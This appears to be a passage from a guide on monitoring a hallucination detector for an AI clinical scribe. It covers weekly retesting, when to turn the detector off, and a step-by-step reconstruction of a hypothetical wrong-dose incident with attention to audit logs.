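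Rerunning the fixed test set every week would reveal the problem much sooner. Of 300 known hallucinations, the detector would catch about 120, down from about 240. Weekly tests would also detect unannounced supplier updates. They can't detect a change in the hospital's own notes, so reviewers would still need to sample claims that passed.

The team should decide in advance under what conditions it will switch the detector off. It also needs to tell clinicians when it does so, because they may otherwise assume that a note without flags is sound.

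### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose a patient faints at home after taking 100 mg of losartan, and the family doctor finds that the hospital had meant to start 50 mg. An investigator could proceed in this order:

1. Stop any scheduled deletion of the audio, transcript and audit records for that visit.
2. Compare the audio, the transcript, the scribe's draft, the signed note and the prescription to find where 100 mg first appeared. The clinician may have typed it after the detector had checked the draft.
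3. Look up the detector's verdict. If it flagged the dose, find out whether the flag appeared on the screen and what the clinician did with it.
4. If the detector passed the dose, use the replay test to find out whether the evidence was missing, misplaced or misread.
5. Search other notes made with the same versions for the same fault, and contact any patients affected.

The second and third steps need information beyond the verdict: the successive versions of the note, the time each flag appeared on screen, and the clinician's response. This information also shows how individual clinicians work. If managers use the data to discipline staff, clinicians will probably start clicking through every passage without reading it, and the logs will become much less useful for finding out what went wrong.
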